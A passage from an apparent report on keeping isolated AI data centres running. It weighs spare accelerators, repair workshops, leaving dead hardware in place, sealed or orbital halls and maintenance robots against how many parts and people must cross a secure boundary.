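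Even in the best case, the policy is expensive. To have 100,000 working accelerators after four years, the owner would have to start with about 111,000. The extra ones also need servers, network ports and power, so they add roughly $560 million to a $5 billion cluster. Buying a new accelerator for each failure over the same four years would cost about $310 million, even if the site destroyed all the old ones. For the extra money, the owner gets some additional training capacity in the early years, and about seven fewer parts a day cross the boundary in each direction.

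Future chips might fail more gradually. *Oobleck* (2025) proposes accelerators that lose some performance with each fault and need replacing only after several faults (three in the paper's model). If faults were independent and occurred at a rate of 2.6% per accelerator per year, fewer than 20 of 100,000 accelerators would have three faults within four years. Real faults tend to strike the same chip repeatedly, so the true number would be higher. In synchronous training, however, a slightly slower accelerator delays all the others unless the software gives it less work.

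Failing in place can also be temporary. If the vendor insists on replacing accelerators itself, the site could leave dead ones installed and admit the vendor's engineers once every three months. About 630 accelerators would be dead by the end of each quarter. If each one idled its whole eight-GPU server, up to 5% of the cluster would be idle by then, or up to 2.5% on average over the quarter.

### Reserve capacity and permanent losses

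Studies of failures often recommend overprovisioning, or installing more accelerators than a job needs. In an early version of their study of Delta, Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs with a 1% hourly chance of failure. The job needed 160 extra GPUs, or 20%, if recovery took 40 minutes, but only 5% if it took five minutes. The revised version puts the requirement at 5%.

These percentages measure availability, and most of the unavailable GPUs will soon return to service after a reset or reboot. A reserve for temporary faults can stay about the same size for years, but dead hardware accumulates. A site that leaves dead hardware in place needs spares for both, so at the central rate it might need 5% for recoveries plus 10% to cover the accelerators that die within four years.

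The projection of 20% is also hard to reconcile with its inputs. Even if each of the 800 GPUs had a 1% chance of failing every hour, only about

800 × 0.01 × 40/60 ≈ 5

would be in recovery at a time. Most of the 160 extra GPUs would have to compensate for something else, such as repeated work. An isolated site should calculate its reserve from its own recovery times instead of copying the percentage.

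### Data centres that nobody can enter

Microsoft tested an extreme version of failing in place in 2018, when it lowered a sealed steel container with 864 servers into the sea off Orkney, Scotland, and left it there for two years. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land. Microsoft suspected this was because the container held dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than ordinary air, and because nobody was inside to knock the equipment. Lyu and colleagues also mention that repair work sometimes interrupts neighbouring servers.

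If accelerators in a sealed hall failed at one-eighth of the usual rate, as Microsoft's underwater servers did, only 1.3% would fail in four years. If each failure disabled a whole eight-GPU server, the cluster would lose 10% of its capacity instead of 57%. But the underwater machines were ordinary servers, not accelerators under the heat and load of a training run, and Microsoft has since ended the project.

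Without that improvement, failures of server boards, network cards and the first link from each accelerator would raise a sealed hall's four-year capacity loss from 10% to about 20% at the central rates, even if every fault were perfectly contained. The owner would have to build a quarter more capacity than it needed. Lyu and colleagues judged the cost of such sites prohibitive unless servers could keep working with failed parts. Their simulations used failure records from ordinary data centres, so the results don't include any gain in reliability from sealing the hall.

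Data centres in orbit would also need replacement hardware, delivered over a greater distance. Universe Today describes a proposal by Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to build them from modules that robots can exchange. A one-megawatt cluster would need about 400 exchanges a year, including upgrades. A one-gigawatt cluster would need 400,000 a year and up to 25 tonnes of new parts a day. A crew of four to six technicians would cost $500 million to $1.5 billion a year. Companies planning orbital data centres mostly intend to launch extra hardware and discard the satellites when they wear out. The distance makes theft harder, but both approaches still require replacements.

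RAND's design for secure inference sites, where finished models answer requests, has restricted physical access, fixed software and limited connectivity. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that these constraints make them unsuitable for many other uses. A closed building suits inference better than training because when one server breaks, the others can keep answering requests with their own copies of the model, and because a finished model needs fewer software changes than an experimental training run.

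### What robots can do so far

Most robots now working in data centres don't repair anything. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) lists patrols, environmental sensing and remote assistance among their jobs. In Fortune, Angelo (2026) describes four-legged robots, costing about $300,000 each, that patrol large sites. These robots might replace some guards but not technicians.

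Meta is testing robots on real maintenance jobs, including swapping network cables, restarting servers and reseating hardware, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. The technology site tbreak adds that Meta has been testing two dual-arm robots for cabling work in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Other robots are learning to reseat components at a campus in Ohio.

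The robots are still slower than technicians. They have trouble with cables on the floor, and people have to open doors for them or guide them between buildings. An inventory robot that Meta is also testing for inspections can't tell a red indicator light from a green one. Techstrong IT reports that Meta says its expansion requires more skilled staff and that it has started a large training programme.

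Cables are the main obstacle because they bend, overlap and hide the socket that the robot needs to reach. A Microsoft robotics team reports on its web page, *CRAFT*, that its robot removed and replaced every connector on a GB200 switch. For crowded racks, the team developed a chopstick-like tool that pushes cables aside while a second arm inserts the transceiver. These are research demonstrations, with no published failure rate over months of routine work.

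Robotics and Automation News' *SoftBank develops ‘robot-friendly’ server rack to enable automation at data centers* describes a SoftBank rack design from September 2025 that has no cables, so that a robot can pull out a faulty server and insert another. DatacenterDynamics reports that Google is testing robots to handle hard drives, which are also fairly easy to swap because they slide in and out.

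Harder jobs still need technicians, who have to drain coolant, detach cooling plates, replace boards and work out what to do when the diagnosis is wrong. Wen and colleagues note that some faults involve several problems at once, such as a power fault that disrupts connected network switches.

One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of some workloads. If robots did 80% of the isolated site's 40 short visits and 5.6 transceiver or cable swaps a day, they would save about 73 person-hours a day under the two-person rule and reduce the team from 46 technicians to 26. This estimate is optimistic, and there would be no savings if people had to watch the robots.

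Robots also add equipment to the Red Zone. A mobile robot carries cameras, storage, firmware and usually a radio. The SL5 draft bans radios, so the robot would have to exchange data through a cable at its charging point. The robot will also break down, so the site should keep it inside permanently and train its own staff to repair it. Otherwise, the robot's maker will become one more vendor that needs access.

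### The options compared

The table uses the central estimates of 20 parts a day in each direction, 46 technicians under the two-person rule and a $5 billion cluster. The workshop row assumes that a quarter of accelerator repairs succeed. A site can combine the measures in several rows. With any of them, it can also cut the number of parts going out to almost zero by destroying or keeping the parts it removes.

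| Option | Parts out per day | Parts in per day | People | Cost | Lost capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vendor returns | 20 | 20 | 46 technicians, plus any vendor visits | Normal support fees | About 0.3% in repair |
| 90-day stock of spares | 20, but they can wait | An average of 20, in about four deliveries a year | Unchanged | $21 million for accelerators | Very little |
| Repair workshop | 18 | 18, plus small components | About 15 more specialists | About $3 million a year in wages, plus equipment; saves about $19 million in accelerators | Very little |
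| Small faults left in place | 17 to 18 | 17 to 18 | Slightly fewer technicians | Mostly software | Small if the job can spare the parts |
| Vendor repairs once a quarter | 20 on average | 20 on average | Four vendor visits a year for accelerators | Idle servers | 2.5% on average with eight-GPU servers |
| Dead accelerators left in place | 13 | 13 | About 15 fewer technicians | About $560 million at the start | 10% after four years at best; 57% if each failure disables a server of eight |
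| Sealed hall | 0 | 0 | Nobody | About $1.25 billion at the start | 20% after four years at best |
| Robots for cables and reseating | 20 | 20 | Up to 20 fewer technicians | No public price for repair robots | Depends on their speed |
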